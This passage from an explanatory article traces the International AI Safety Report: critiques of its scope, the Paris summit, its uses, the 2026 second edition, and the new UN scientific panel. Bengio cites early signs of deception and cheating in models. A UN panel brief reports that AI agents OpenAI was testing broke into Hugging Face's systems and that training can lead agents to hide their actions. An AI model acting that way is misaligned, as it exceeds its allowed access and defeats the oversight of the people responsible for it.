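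Dobbe also objected that the report lists risks without discussing whether the list is complete or how the writers chose it. The report recommends system safety approaches at the start of its part on managing risks, but leaves them out of the executive summary. Dobbe went much further than the report, concluding that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, partly because a system with so many possible uses is too flexible to make safe.

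The first objection describes the report accurately, but the writers had never hidden their focus on technical methods. The objection about the choice of risks is harder to answer, because there is no public account of how the writers chose them. Neither Bengio nor the writers are known to have replied to Dobbe. In a note to the interim report, Bengio had said he was confident that limiting it to general-purpose AI was right, and that covering more subjects would mean covering each in less depth. His defence of that limit does not explain the choice of risks.

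Pouget and colleagues had already criticised the project in 2024 for its narrow scope, limited range of stakeholders and short mandate, although they thought it had accomplished a great deal in little time. The later reviews by companies and civil society partly addressed the criticism about stakeholders. Claire Dennis, one of Pouget's co-authors, was then at GovAI, which also has a staff page for Ben Clifford of the secretariat. This makes it a little more likely that she is the Claire Dennis in the secretariat, but does not confirm it.

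Few named critics have said that the report gave speculative risks too much room. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the Panel, came closest with his complaint about the interim report's negative tone. Sayash Kapoor, who led the full report's section on open models, told Ali that the wider debate had shifted from evidence towards "speculation and existential risks of AI". His example of weak evidence was a 2023 MIT class which showed that a language model could help someone create a bioweapon, although all the information was also on Wikipedia. But Kapoor considered the report itself a useful, evidence-based overview.

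Bengio has since responded in general terms to the charge of speculation. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview for the launch of the second edition, he said that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year" and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models. Such evidence justifies discussing these risks, but it does not settle how much space the report should give them relative to harms that are already common, such as scams.

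No named critic is known to have argued publicly that the report was too cautious. Bengio's remarks in Paris were far more alarming than the report, which on loss of control says only that experts disagree. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded only that an annual report was too slow.

The report's lack of policy recommendations has also drawn less public criticism than one might expect. Bengio told the Associated Press that the report did not aim to "propose a particular way to evaluate systems or anything", and the writers did not rank the risks either. In the 2026 interview he said slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He also argued for an international agreement, but as a researcher and not as Chair.

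The report's neutrality lets a government take part without committing itself to a policy, which probably helped to get the United States and China onto the same list in January 2025. But a minister with a limited budget learns what could go wrong and not what to deal with first. The Chair and the governments were responsible for deciding the report's scope and neutrality, so criticism or praise of either is not a judgment of Snodin's work.

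### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after publication. The report was supposed to inform its discussions, but the hosts and the new US administration had other priorities. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that restricting AI development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Kapoor thought Vance was partly pushing back against the idea that making AI safer requires shutting it down, but warned that if governments explicitly disavowed safety, companies would take greater risks with their products.

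The Straits Times reported that talk of risk and international governance at the Paris summit moved to "backrooms and side discussions", mainly because of US pressure, while President Emmanuel Macron promoted French innovation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and senior adviser to the interim report, felt that the summit had turned from risk to "commercial opportunities". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* contrasts Paris with the 2023 and 2024 summits, which had focused on safety.

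The summit's declaration called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won’t Join International Treaty*. The United States refused to sign it, as did the UK, which had commissioned the report. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* notes that the British government was not explaining its decision, and quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calling the summit a "missed opportunity".

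No known account of the declaration mentions any reference to the report. The timing alone made much influence unlikely, because French officials were already planning a common declaration when the report came out, and diplomats had twelve days to read nearly 300 pages and revise their draft. The refusals to sign also show that praising the report committed officials to little, since Kyle had welcomed it less than two weeks earlier.

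### Documented uses

The clearest use of the report is in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of researchers that April and explicitly builds on the report. The report had described what was known about managing the risks. The Singapore document listed the problems researchers should work on next, in three groups: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

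The participants used the report as a starting point for the Singapore document. This is not independent evidence of the report's authority, because Bengio was one of the document's lead authors, as were Russell and other advisers to the report. The document also did not bind any government or company to fund the research it recommended.

The Australian government republished the report on its industry department's website, with a note on the Australians who had contributed. Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington explained its findings in a 41-slide presentation, *2025 AI Safety Report*. Dobbe used the report as the starting point for an argument about the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI.

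All of this shows that people read and cited the report, but there is no known case of it influencing a decision, such as a minister or regulator crediting it with a change to a law, a budget or a safety test. It may have done so without leaving a record, since officials rarely say which document changed their minds.

### The second edition

The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, before the AI Impact Summit in India. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU had nominated members of its Panel. The nations included China, France, Germany, India and the UK, but the United States was not on the report's list (Bengio, 2026).

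Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The report's published rules do not call for government signatures, so the refusal probably meant the United States did not want a nominee's name on the report. The US government gave no reason. It may have disliked the content, or it may simply have been withdrawing from one more international project.

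The official description of the report's support became more careful at about the same time. In October 2025, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The second edition's press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), instead says that a Panel of nominees backs it, which is closer to what the governments had done.

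Two ministers welcomed the second edition in that press release. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said it gave governments "a strong scientific evidence-base". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, praised its discussion of tests for dangerous capabilities and of "if-then" commitments, in which a company agrees in advance what it will do if a model passes a threshold. Vaishnaw also wanted fair access to computing power and data, and said governments should fill the gaps in the evidence "alongside innovation".

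Press coverage again varied by outlet. *AI Safety Report 2026*, on the German technology site heise online, led with the finding that existing safety practices were insufficient. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* covered deepfakes, including a study in which 15% of UK adults had seen deepfake pornography. China Daily noted that the report made no policy recommendations and quoted its lead writer, Stephen Clare, who thought policymakers should first try to understand a "potentially quite wild situation".

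At the summit in India, experts in a session on the report warned that governments might be unprepared for AI systems that act on their own, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Before the summit, Bengio said he did not expect it to produce treaties, but thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally.

### A permanent home and the UN panel

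The UK hosts the secretariat temporarily under an agreement between its government and the participating countries. In January 2025 the government expected the choice of a permanent home to draw on talks at the UN and in the network of national AI safety institutes. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the OECD and groups of scientists were also considering what they could contribute.

The UN General Assembly instead established its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 experts first met in March 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel must publish a report every year and can also issue shorter briefs, which go through less scientific review.

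Governments disagreed over how much control they should have over the UN panel. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution left the panel's procedures vague because governments could not agree on them, so the experts have to write their own. There was wider agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms.

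The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, including education, human rights, information and democracy. In 2024, Seoighe had asked for Bengio's report to cover all of these. The preliminary report also warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is almost exactly the "evidence dilemma" in Bengio's full report, and may be that report's most visible effect on another institution. The simplest explanation for the similarity is that Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the UN panel.

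When the experts presented their work in Geneva that month, the EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also begun to respond to individual events, as Bengio's report does with its updates. In its first brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The experts found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide their actions. They did not predict a severe loss of control.

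The UN panel and Bengio's report now overlap enough to raise the question of whether to merge them. The UN panel has members from every region and a mandate from the General Assembly, which Bengio's report lacks. But Oweke warns that the panel depends on a fragmented UN system whose agencies compete for money and mandates, and most of its experts have little experience of UN procedure. Bengio's report has an established secretariat and a narrower subject that it can cover in more depth. There is no known decision to merge them or agreement on a permanent home for the secretariat, which was still at the AI Security Institute when the second edition came out.
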